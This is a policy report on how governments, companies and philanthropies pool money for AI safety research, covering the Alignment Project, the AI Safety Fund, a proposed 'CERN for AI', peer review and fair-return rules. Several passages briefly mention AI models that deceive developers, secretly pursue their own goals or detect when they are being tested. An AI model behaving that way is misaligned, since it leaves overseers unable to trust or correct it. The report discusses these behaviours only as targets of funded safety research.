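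In 2023 the researcher Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project, a version of a "CERN for AI" that would only study how to make models safe. It would give scientists from many countries compute and access to advanced models. A full "CERN for AI" might train large models of its own.

The clearest benefit of a joint laboratory is shared compute. To find out whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, a team may have to train similar models dozens of times with small changes, and few universities can afford that. A joint laboratory could also choose experiments for their scientific merit and publish those that fail, which a company may have little reason to do.

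A shared site is harder to justify because AI researchers can use a computing cluster from another continent, whereas particle physicists have to bring their detectors to the beam. The best argument for a site is security. A developer might let outsiders study a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to copy the model) in a guarded building but never send them to 50 universities. A single site could also give scientists from rival countries a permanent place to work together under rules like CERN's ban on taking instructions from governments. Its members would need a firm agreement with the host country, which could otherwise turn scientists away at the border.

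The comparison with CERN is weakest for the models themselves, because CERN owns the world's most powerful collider, while companies own the most capable AI models. CERN's yearly budget is about one five-hundredth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. A laboratory with that budget couldn't keep up by training its own models, so it would need the companies' permission to study theirs. A company could offer an old model, ask to approve papers before publication, or withdraw access after an embarrassing result.

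Joint science programmes may also move too slowly for AI. CERN's members plan to decide in 2028 on their next collider, for use after the present one stops in the early 2040s, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*. AI developers replace their leading models within months. If negotiations over an AI laboratory took as long as those over ITER, its equipment could be obsolete before it opened. Ho and colleagues also worry that such a laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention.

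Supporters have reasonable answers to much of this. Researchers can learn a lot from models that anyone may download, or from smaller ones that they train to misbehave. Governments could legally require developers to give the laboratory access, and 20 governments acting together should get better terms than one university. The laboratory could also rent compute instead of spending years building its own data centre. Many physicists work at CERN even though they could earn more in finance, and some AI researchers might also accept lower pay if the laboratory had enough compute.

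These replies make a good case for a laboratory that develops methods, but a weaker one for a laboratory meant to judge the newest models, because some problems, such as models recognising that they are being tested, may appear only in more capable systems. Legal access also depends on the countries where the leading developers are based. A laboratory without the United States could still do useful research, but most of the companies it wanted to examine would have to cooperate voluntarily.

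If governments build a joint AI facility, CERN's rules are a better model than ITER's division of labour. Members should contribute mostly cash, or compute that works with a common system, because a cluster assembled from each country's preferred chips and software would repeat ITER's problems. They should also copy CERN's charge for late joiners, and sign binding access agreements with developers before paying for the building. Otherwise the facility may go unused, as the Krasnoyarsk fuel plant did.

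## Who has pooled money for AI safety, and with what results?

The best-documented joint fund for AI safety research is the Alignment Project, a British-led scheme that has awarded a little over £27 million. AI companies have a smaller fund. Two larger ventures, one launched at the 2025 Paris summit and one that the United Nations hopes to start, are mainly meant to give more people access to AI. Governments also test models together and support a joint scientific report without pooling money.

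### How the Alignment Project chooses its grantees

The UK AI Security Institute launched the project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital. Universities and non-profits can get grants. Companies may get investment in exchange for shares, but only some backers accept their applications.

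Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project first sent in a short proposal. The institute's researchers shortlisted a proposal only if they judged it relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and thought the team was likely to deliver. Each shortlisted team then had about four weeks to improve its plan with help from a "research sponsor" at the institute. The institute's rules, set out in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), kept these sponsors off the panel that assessed the final applications, since they might favour teams they had helped. A selection board made the final decisions.

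The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. It therefore funded fewer than 8% of all applications and almost 60% of those it shortlisted.

Most of the selection happened at the first stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, and promised an answer a week after the deadline. The short first stage spared hundreds of unsuccessful teams the work of a full application. But the project also wanted people from fields that had never considered alignment, and they probably found it hardest to make their case in 500 words.

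The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying which rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, including what it should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both parts use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

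Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board's job is to guide the direction of the research, and the institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, so his two roles don't show that LawZero got special treatment. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, before OpenAI became a backer. In a field this small, a fund can hardly find expert advisers without such ties, but it could publish who withdrew from which decisions.

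### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The fund grew by £12 million between its launch and February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment groups joined. Only a few of the individual contributions are public:

| Backer | Contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | Grant |
| AWS | Up to £5 million | Computing credits |
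| Canada | C$1 million (about £550,000) | Grants to Canadian projects |
| Australia | Not published | Not published |
| Britain | No separate figure | Public money from several bodies |

British public money comes from the AI Security Institute, the research funder UKRI, and ARIA, an agency for high-risk research. Without separate figures for these three bodies, nobody outside the coalition can work out how much of the £27 million Britain paid. It is also unclear whether the total includes the AWS credits. If it does, compute credits could have made up almost a third of the funding at launch.

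The Government of Canada (2025) announced its C$1 million contribution when the whole fund stood at C$29 million, making its share about 3.4%. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported that Canada's money went to four Canadian projects, each of which gets C$165,000 for one year. That is about £90,000 at the exchange rate Canada used, compared with an average of roughly £450,000 per project across the whole fund. One of the four, led by Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, will estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal.

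The first year of these grants costs C$660,000. The projects may get a second year, but extending all four on the same terms would bring the total cost to C$1.32 million, more than Canada promised.

The Alignment Project is therefore only partly a common pot. Applicants fill in one form and the institute organises the reviews, but each backer may score applications by its own criteria, and some money stays in the backer's own country. This probably helped to bring Canada in, since a minister can more easily defend spending on researchers in Toronto and Edmonton than a payment to London. But earmarked money may not go to the best proposals. Money reserved for Canadian researchers can't go to a stronger team in Kenya, for instance, even if every reviewer prefers that team.

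OpenAI's contribution raises a different worry, because the company may want research that suits its products. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money would not influence the selection process and would only allow more vetted projects to be funded. This is fairly believable because applicants had submitted their full proposals by mid-October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the money.

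The late money also seems to have funded projects that would otherwise have gone without. At £450,000 each, £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60. This estimate is rough because the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Some of the teams that would have missed out might have found another funder, but alternatives were scarce. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The first round of the Alignment Project was about three times as large.

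### What happened to the second round

In February 2026, DSIT said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer, and in March the project's website still gave summer as the expected reopening date. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's web page *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grant schemes.

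The institute gave no reason on the site. A shortage of money is a likely one, because the first round had awarded more than £27 million, apparently everything the backers had contributed, and a second round of the same size would have needed new contributions. AFP reported that Britain promised the institute a further £120 million in October. That money might pay for a second round, but the government described its purpose more broadly.

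The cancelled round matters more for alignment research than a similar funding gap would for equipment, because a university may hesitate to hire a researcher if it can't tell whether another grant will follow the first. The institute had also invited the more than 700 teams it turned down to revise their ideas and apply again.

It is too early to know whether the Alignment Project has made any AI system safer. The institute recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, so some could run until 2028. Its own team will review the final reports, and no independent evaluation of the programme has appeared. So far, the programme has shown that governments, companies and charities can agree on a set of grants within seven months, and that far more researchers want this money than can get it.

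### The companies' AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with four philanthropic partners. The partners include Schmidt Sciences, which also supports the Alignment Project, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund has a little over $10 million for research on the safety of advanced models and on independent ways of testing them.

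The second of the AI Safety Fund's two rounds gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and the California Institute of Technology is developing ways to detect dangerous proteins that AI has helped to design. These projects are useful, and the average grant of about $450,000 is enough to pay a small team. But the fund is tiny relative to the size of the companies that back it, and its donors have not turned it into a regular source of grants.

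Its independence has also weakened. The companies first chose the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, to run the fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, the Forum took over management, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An industry body whose members build the models now manages grants for testing them. Outside reviewers could still choose well, and the philanthropic partners may object if they don't, but a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to avoid embarrassing the companies.

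### Current AI and the UN's plans

France announced Current AI, a partnership meant to develop AI in the public interest, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. It began with $400 million in commitments and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers include the French government, Google, Salesforce and several large American foundations. Other governments, including those of Germany, India and Kenya, also support it. Its work is meant to include open datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI systems to account.

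Some of that helps safety. Open tools for examining a model could be as useful to a safety researcher as to a hospital. But a dataset that helps AI understand a neglected language, however worthwhile, is not AI safety work. Counting all $400 million would make international safety funding look more than ten times as large as the Alignment Project, when the part relevant to safety may well be smaller than that project.

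The UN's plans are also about access. A UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in September 2024, and that month the UN's members asked the secretary-general to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI skills and equipment in developing countries. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for training, data and affordable computing power. The $3 billion was a target, and the fund did not yet exist.

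The table compares the four initiatives.

| Initiative | Main purpose | Amount announced | Progress | Share for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Research on keeping AI under control | Over £27 million | About 60 grants awarded | All |
| AI Safety Fund | Research and tests for advanced models | Over $10 million | Two rounds of grants | All |
| Current AI | Open data and tools | $400 million, with a goal of $2.5 billion | Total paid by donors unclear | Probably small |
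| UN fund | Skills and compute for poorer countries | Target of $3 billion | Still a proposal in February 2026 | Probably small |

None of the amounts in the table is a yearly budget. The first two are closest to the funds the Venice signatories wanted, and together they total less than $50 million.

There is a reasonable case for linking the UN's aims with safety. A country with no one able to test AI systems can't apply safeguards well, and its government may see safety rules as a way for rich countries to protect their lead. A fund that trained local testers and gave them compute would address both problems. However, if donors pay for general access to AI and call it safety, poorer countries could end up with more AI systems and no better means of checking them. To prevent this, the fund would need a separate budget line for safety.

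### Cooperation without a common budget

The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members pay no dues and choose which exercises to join.

Joint tests are the most substantial part of this work. According to Australia's AI Safety Institute, which has joined several, the tests have covered how countries test general-purpose models, how AI performs in different languages, and whether AI agents leak data, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks. In the language exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes ran similar tests in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An institute working alone would have struggled to judge the answers in Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean, even though it could have translated the questions.

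Joint testing exercises also show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. If they don't, the difference may come from a small choice in how they ran the test. Without agreed methods, a developer could pick whichever result it liked. Such methods cost little to develop and are hard to keep from others, so they are one of the clearer public goods in this field.

The network has been less successful at raising money. At the San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fake images, but the governments planned to spend their shares through their own agencies. The American share was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the next year. The network had no shared budget or funding formula, so nobody else had to make up the loss.

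In December 2025 the network replaced "safety institutes" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The American and British institutes had already changed their own names. The network's new name made membership easier to defend in Washington, where the new administration associated "AI safety" with excessive regulation. Britain now coordinates the network. The United States is still a member, which matters a great deal because most of the leading developers are American.

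Limiting the subject to measurement may have kept the Americans in, but measuring problems doesn't oblige anyone to fix them. Members also still sign agreements in pairs. GovTech Review's *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the two countries signed one in May 2026 that covers sharing information between their institutes. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that in October the British institute was testing the newest models after working with developers and the American government. Two governments that trust each other can share more about secret or unreleased models than ten can.

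### Who pays for the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Governments asked for it at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio chairs it, more than 100 independent experts contribute, and over 30 countries have nominated members of its advisory panel. Anyone can read it for free, so it is close to a pure public good.

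Britain pays most of the visible cost. Its government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat that organises the work. Other countries mainly contribute the time of the experts they nominate. This resembles the four-state example, in which A pays and the rest benefit, except that here the other countries give the report credibility that Britain couldn't buy. A report by British officials alone would carry much less weight in Beijing or Nairobi.

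China has taken part in the report from the start. The United States backed the first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, in February 2026. The report appeared anyway because it has one committed sponsor and does not require everyone to agree. As with the Alignment Project, no other country has promised to take over if a future British government loses interest, although Canada, France or the European Union could easily afford to.

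### Which governments would pay for more?

The AI summits have become less useful for raising money for safety. At Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. By the Paris summit, the host was more interested in investment and access, and both the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. In 2026, around 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The larger group committed to less on safety, as Barrett's theory of treaties would predict.

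The United States is unlikely to contribute to any fund that the UN controls. In February 2026, 117 governments voted to appoint the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and the United States was one of only two that voted against. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and chief American delegate in New Delhi, said that the United States rejected global governance of AI. It has been much more willing to cooperate on technical tests, so an American agency might spend money at home on a research problem agreed with other countries, even if Congress would never approve dues.

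China supports a leading role for the UN and in July 2025 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. It would probably rather pay for a body it helped to design than join a fund run by a British ministry. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which do not require a budget.

The most plausible remaining funders are a group of middle-sized and rich countries. Each is exposed to risks from models that foreign companies mostly build, and none can pay for enough research alone. Britain, Canada and Australia have already joined one fund. France and Canada signed the Paris call of November 2026, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union belong to the network and have their own staff for this work. Some Gulf states also have the money and a strong interest in AI, but they have invested mainly in data centres and companies.

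A government that is willing to join may not be willing to pay a large amount. If ten governments each gave what Canada gave, they would raise about £5.5 million, slightly less than OpenAI's single grant. To raise £100 million a year, each of the ten would have to give £10 million every year, about 18 times Canada's contribution. Several of them could easily afford this, but they have had little reason to offer it while Britain pays for the administration and publishes the results.

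### Small coalitions or universal bodies?

Speed is the best argument for a small coalition led by one country. The British institute already had staff, a payment system and legal powers to make grants, so the Alignment Project needed no treaty. It chose 60 projects less than seven months after it opened. The UN's proposal was 17 months old when Guterres announced his target in New Delhi. A universal body has to satisfy members with different aims, and might have spent those months arguing over whether "safety" includes unemployment or military AI.

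Critics object that such coalitions leave out most of the world. Three governments support the Alignment Project, while the UN has 193 members. The backers decide which dangers deserve attention, and they may care more about a model that deceives its developer than about one that gives bad medical advice in Hausa. People of any nationality could apply, but the winners came from only eight countries. Countries that had no part in choosing the research also have less reason to trust the findings, particularly if others use them to justify rules those countries must obey.

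The exclusion does little harm when a team is developing a new safety technique, as long as it publishes. Wide participation is much more valuable for forming a shared view of the risks or designing safeguards that have to work everywhere, so it made sense for the International AI Safety Report to seek nominees from 30 countries even though one government runs it. A small coalition can fund the work and still invite outsiders to help choose the questions.

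The Alignment Project's rules on publication are weak. Grantees own their results, but the institute decides case by case whether to limit their publication. Projects with private investors may face more restrictions for commercial reasons. Some caution is sensible, because a paper on how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. But a coalition of three governments that claims to work for everyone should publish by default and explain its exceptions. It can already share results more widely, because each grantee gives the project a free worldwide licence to use them, which the project can pass on to others.

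For research, a small coalition is the better choice at present, mainly because nobody has offered a universal body the money or the authority. The coalition's most urgent problem is that it depends on a single sponsor, as applicants waiting for a second round discovered. Multi-year pledges would help, as would a second government ready to run the reviews if Britain stops. The coalition could also reserve part of its money for teams in countries that don't contribute. Ten percent of £27 million would pay for six average projects.

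## How should joint money be allocated?

A joint fund must decide which subjects to support before it can choose between projects. The obvious starting point is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which researchers, companies and officials from about a dozen countries produced in 2025 and updated in 2026. It shows which subjects experts consider important, but not how much to spend on each or who should get the money.

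### From a list of topics to a budget

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) aimed to include points with broad support in *The Singapore Consensus*, and grouped them into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. A committee of eight academics drafted the first edition from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas by governments, companies and other scientists. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments.

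The second edition came out of a similar meeting in May 2026, with people from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) moved societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, from the control area into a new fourth area, because they thought the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also gave more weight to models that anyone can download, which they estimated were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

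Neither edition attaches a sum to any topic, and the contributors to the second did not all agree on how to rank the topics. Even an agreed ranking would not be enough to set a budget, because the best use of the next dollar depends on what other funders already pay for. Suppose that research on testing models is worth three times as much as research on verifying commitments, and that each doubling of spending on a subject adds the same benefit, as in the four-state example. The best split of total spending is then three to one. If other funders spend $80 million on testing and nothing on verification, a joint fund with $40 million should put $10 million into testing and $30 million into verification, bringing the totals to $90 million and $30 million. Most of the fund's money goes to the less important subject because other funders already pay for most of the testing research.

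To make this calculation, the fund would need to know what everyone else spends on each topic, and public figures are not nearly detailed enough. It would also need to know whether a topic has enough good researchers to use the money. A yearly survey of funders, broken down by the Singapore topics, would be cheap and help a lot.

### How well can reviewers judge proposals?

Most research funders rely on peer review, in which other specialists score each proposal. These specialists often disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of applications to four Norwegian funders. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call "good".

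Replacing harsh or generous reviewers would not reduce disagreement much, since consistent harshness or generosity explained only 3.1% of it. Choosing better specialists would not help much either, because reviewers picked for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

A fund can get more reliable scores by using more reviewers. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability:

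R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, the reliability of a single reviewer's score (r) was 0.26. At that level, averaging the scores of three reviewers would give a reliability of about 0.51, and passing 0.75 would require nine. The Alignment Project received about 800 applications, so assigning nine reviewers to each would require about 7,200 reviews, a heavy load for a small field whose members are also applying for the money.

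Some evidence is more favourable to peer review. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who judged applications to a European Union scheme for researchers. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several of the low estimates of agreement come from studies of only the best applications, which are the hardest to tell apart. But a fund still has to tell good applications apart near its cut-off.

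The evidence that reviewers' scores predict results is also weak. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of 6,873 American heart and lung research grants. When one grant led to a highly cited paper and another did not, reviewers had ranked the successful one higher only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure understates reviewers' ability because the study covered only funded projects, and reviewers had already rejected the weakest proposals.

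Wang's own study avoids the problem by using a machine-learning conference that publishes the scores of rejected papers. He asked what would have happened if the organisers had accepted 10% more papers each year from among 10,625 rejections. Papers chosen by their average score later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, and the latter did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

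Wang's result is a reason to doubt the golden ticket, a popular reform that lets one reviewer fund a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The result is not decisive, because Wang inferred enthusiasm from the scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket might choose more carefully. He could also trace citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

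Citations are a poor measure of a paper's value to safety. A paper showing that a popular safeguard fails might prevent serious harm yet attract few citations. The conference evidence is also mixed. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (2024) describes an experiment at another machine-learning conference in 2014, where two committees independently reviewed the same papers. They agreed more often than expected by chance, but surprisingly little, and the scores of accepted papers had no significant link to later citations.

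### Alternatives to the panel

A fund can instead hire programme managers and let them choose projects, as the American energy research agency ARPA-E does. According to Wang, its managers favour proposals that reviewers disagree about or call creative, and this has not noticeably harmed short-term results. A manager can also move quickly and stop a project that isn't working, which suits a field that changes as fast as AI. But a manager's blind spots become the fund's, and members of an international fund would also watch closely for an American manager favouring Americans.

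Another approach is to keep several evaluators' judgements separate instead of averaging them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes how the fund does this for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Each evaluator estimates how valuable the first dollars to an applicant would be and how quickly the value falls as the grant grows. A computer then simulates how the money would be spent if Tallinn delegated more of it to one evaluator or another.

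Suppose three evaluators score one project 9, 2 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. A panel that averages the scores prefers the second project, by 5 to 4.3. If each evaluator controls a third of the money, the first project's supporter can fund it alone. This protects unusual ideas, but it relies on one evaluator's enthusiasm, which did no better than a lottery in Wang's study. Estimating the value of each extra dollar has a clearer advantage, because a fund can see when a promising project needs $200,000 and would waste $1 million.

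Prizes pay only for results, so a fund doesn't have to predict which teams will succeed. They work best when anyone can tell whether a team has met the target. A fund might offer $5 million for a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a downloadable model so that nobody can train it back in. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning and costs of $800,000 would gain $200,000 on average, but most university teams couldn't afford the likely loss. Judges would also struggle to confirm that a method worked, since an attacker might defeat it a month later. The fund could pay half the prize at once and the rest if the method survives a year of attempts to break it.

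Ordinary peer review already involves a good deal of luck, so allocating grants by lottery is less strange than it sounds. Wang cites an Australian study which estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers. In one of its schemes, the Health Research Council of New Zealand removes weak proposals and then draws lots among the rest, and its applicants favour this by about two to one. A draw is quick and can't favour a reviewer's friends. But Wang found that average scores did better than a lottery among all rejected papers, so ignoring the scores entirely would be wasteful.

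A sensible fund would combine these methods. It could accept the proposals with clearly high average scores, draw lots among those whose scores are too close to separate, and give programme managers a small part of the budget for urgent or odd ideas. It could offer prizes for the few problems with a clear test of success.

### Giving members their money back

Member states may care more about where the money goes than about funding the best proposals. Under a rule of fair return, also called geographical return or geo-return, each member's researchers and companies get contracts roughly in proportion to what that member pays.

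The European Space Agency (ESA) is the best-known user of the rule. About 20% of its budget goes to compulsory activities, mostly science, which members fund according to the size of their economies. The Space Review reports that members choose whether to join the remaining programmes, and those that join expect a proportional share of the contracts. A minister can then present a payment to ESA as support for jobs at home.

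Critics reply that geo-return forces ESA to choose suppliers partly by nationality. *ESA is reviewing its geo-return policy* quotes a European Commission report that calls the rule "a source of economic inefficiency". France, Europe's largest space power, also criticises it regularly, as de Selding notes in *ESA*. Countries with young space industries could lose more from a change, since their firms might win few contracts in open competition.

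ESA is trying to loosen the rule without dropping it. For a competition to develop new rockets, it planned to let the main contractors pick their best teams from any member country, and rework the list of subcontractors later if necessary. Some industry officials doubted that governments would accept this, according to de Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules*.

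Whether a fund should use fair return depends on whether members would contribute without it. Suppose countries E and F can each pay $50 million into an AI safety fund. Projects in E produce $1.50 of benefit per dollar, and those in F produce 80 cents. If both countries would pay anyway, the fund can spend everything in E and produce $150 million of benefit. Fair return would spend F's half of the money in F and reduce the benefit to $115 million. But if F would refuse to pay without a guaranteed return, fair return is the better rule, because E's money alone would produce only $75 million.

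Exact returns are also impractical in a small fund. A member that paid 1% of a £27 million scheme would be due £270,000, which is less than the Alignment Project's average grant. A fund that needs the rule to attract members should apply it to only part of the money and measure each member's balance over several years. It could apply the rule first to things many countries can supply equally well, such as computing time, and leave research grants to open competition.

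### What can rivals work on together?

If the members include geopolitical rivals, some topics may be too sensitive to share. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of technical work against the four risks described earlier, and the table summarises their reasoning.

| Area | Advancing capabilities everywhere | Helping a rival catch up | Exposing secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
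| Verification mechanisms | Mostly unlikely | Avoidable in many cases | Possible, if the work needs details of chips or data centres | A partner could hide a backdoor |
| Shared protocols | Little risk | Little risk | Little risk on non-sensitive topics | No direct access, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because it has many uses | Less likely, since everyone can use it | Possible, if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse the compute or insert a backdoor |
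| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible, through methods that draw out a model's full abilities | Possible for cyber or weapons tests | Joint tests may give access to models |

Verification mechanisms are good candidates for joint funding because they can confirm a claim without revealing much else. For example, checking how much compute a company used to train a model need not reveal how to build a better one. Rivals could reduce the risk of backdoors in verification tools by developing them in public and paying outsiders to find faults. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also good candidates because they mostly consist of information every side already has.

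Evaluations are harder to share because a good test can also help a developer. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" can help testers find out what it can do, but also makes it perform better. They suggest limiting cooperation on evaluations to less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

Their ranking covers only risks, so a fund can't use it alone to set a budget. Protocols are safe to work on together, but writing them costs little, so they would use only a small part of a large fund. Verification mechanisms look like a better use of a shared budget. They are technically immature, and a rival is more likely to trust a method that its own scientists helped to build. The case is weaker for mechanisms inside AI chips, because the designers might have to reveal more than their governments would allow.

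### One fund or several?

The best argument for one fund is that applicants and reviewers do the work once. If 800 teams each spend ten working days on an application, that takes about 36 years of working time in total, or close to 110 years if they apply to three funds with different forms. Separate funds may also buy tools that don't work together. A report from the Belfer Center at Harvard calls fragmentation the largest single source of inefficiency in European space procurement, where each national satellite network has its own interfaces.

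The best argument for several funds is that they make different mistakes. If three funds each reject 40% of good proposals and judge independently, all three will reject only 6.4% of them, compared with 40% for a single fund. Several funds can also serve different applicants. In the year to March 2023, the charitable Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made 263 grants averaging about $35,000, far smaller than the grants most governments would want to administer.

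Supporters of diversity among funds tend to overlook a drawback. If each of the three funds accepts 20% of bad proposals, almost half of the bad proposals will get funded by at least one of them. This wastes money when a project is merely useless, but it is more serious when the research could help attackers, because the least careful fund decides whether the work goes ahead. The funds may also be less independent than they look, since AI safety is a small field and they would probably consult many of the same people.

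Several funds seem better than one for most research. A new safety technique is close to a best-shot good, so the world gains more from one surprising success than it loses from several failures. The funds could share an application form and a list of funded projects, but they should score proposals separately, because much of the benefit of having several funds comes from their independent judgments. They should also agree on a common check for dangerous research. A single fund makes more sense for a large computing cluster or a shared set of tests, where duplication is expensive and everyone needs to use the same resource.

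### When AI companies help to pay

A company can influence research by helping to set priorities, long before anyone chooses a grantee. The committee for the 2025 Singapore Consensus consisted of academics. The 2026 committee also included Chris Meserole, who heads the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

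Company researchers are worth including because they know which problems appear in the newest models, sometimes months before anyone outside does. But their employers gain more from research on some topics, such as reliability, than on others. For example, research on how to detect what a company does with its unreleased models may lead to new restrictions on those employers.

The 2026 text gives little sign that the companies got their way. Bengio and colleagues call for ways for outside authorities to learn more about the AI systems that companies use internally, and write that market incentives alone failed to prevent some incidents that researchers had known how to avoid for years. Still, a general list is easy to agree to when nobody has to pay for it, and companies would have more reason to press their case if the list were used to allocate millions of dollars.

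A fund can let companies suggest topics and explain technical problems, but should not let them rank topics or score proposals. Companies should pay into the general budget before the fund announces its priorities, so that they can't reward the fund for choosing priorities that suit them. Company employees who give technical advice should not see competitors' unpublished ideas.

None of this removes the subtler pressure on researchers who may hope to work for the same companies. The fund can reduce it by guaranteeing their right to publish unwelcome results and by funding projects for long enough that they don't need a company's goodwill the following year.

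### Research, implementation and poorer states

The fund also has to divide its money between developing new methods and getting existing ones adopted. The right balance differs by problem. Bengio and colleagues consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and think the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, low adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove. More money for detection research would achieve less there than helping small companies install filters. But nobody yet has a reliable way to test a model that detects it is being tested, so that problem needs research first.

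Leading developers should generally pay for their own safeguards, for the same reasons that incremental-cost payments to them are awkward. A joint fund can do more for models that anyone can download. The company that releases such a model may earn little from it and no longer controls it, so it has less reason and ability to protect the public. The fund could pay for shared filters that keep dangerous material out of training data and for independent tests before release.

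Poorer states need a separate budget, because they will usually lose an open competition for research grants. Their universities have fewer AI specialists and less compute, so reviewers who judge proposals only on scientific merit will tend to favour Stanford or Oxford. But some work, such as testing models in local languages, is hard to do outside those states.

Local testers would need several years of pay as well as training and compute, since the best graduates of a short course might otherwise leave for better-paid jobs abroad. The fund should also ask these governments which risks concern them most. The Singapore contributors drafted their text in English and acknowledge that they represented only some parts of the world.

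No good evidence supports an exact split. A new fund might begin with about 60% for research, 25% for implementation and 15% for capacity in poorer states, then revise the shares each year. The research share should fall as methods mature, and the capacity share should rise if the first testing teams find problems that richer countries missed.

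## How can funders check that their money bought safety work?

For a $1 million pledge to AI safety work to succeed, the donor has to pay, a team has to do the work, the work has to produce a result, and the result has to lower some risk. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones went well. The early steps are the easiest to check, but a funder cares most about the last one.

| Link | What to check | Who can check it | What a check may miss |
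|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Amount, dates and what counts | The fund, other donors, journalists | Old money announced as new |
| Payment | Whether the money arrived | Auditors | Gifts in kind priced too high |
| Activity | Whether the team did the work | Auditors, local agents, visiting specialists | Work the team would have done anyway |
| Result | Whether the method works | Researchers who repeat the experiment | Failures on newer models |
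| Reduced risk | Whether developers use it and it prevents harm | Independent evaluators | Disasters that would not have happened anyway |

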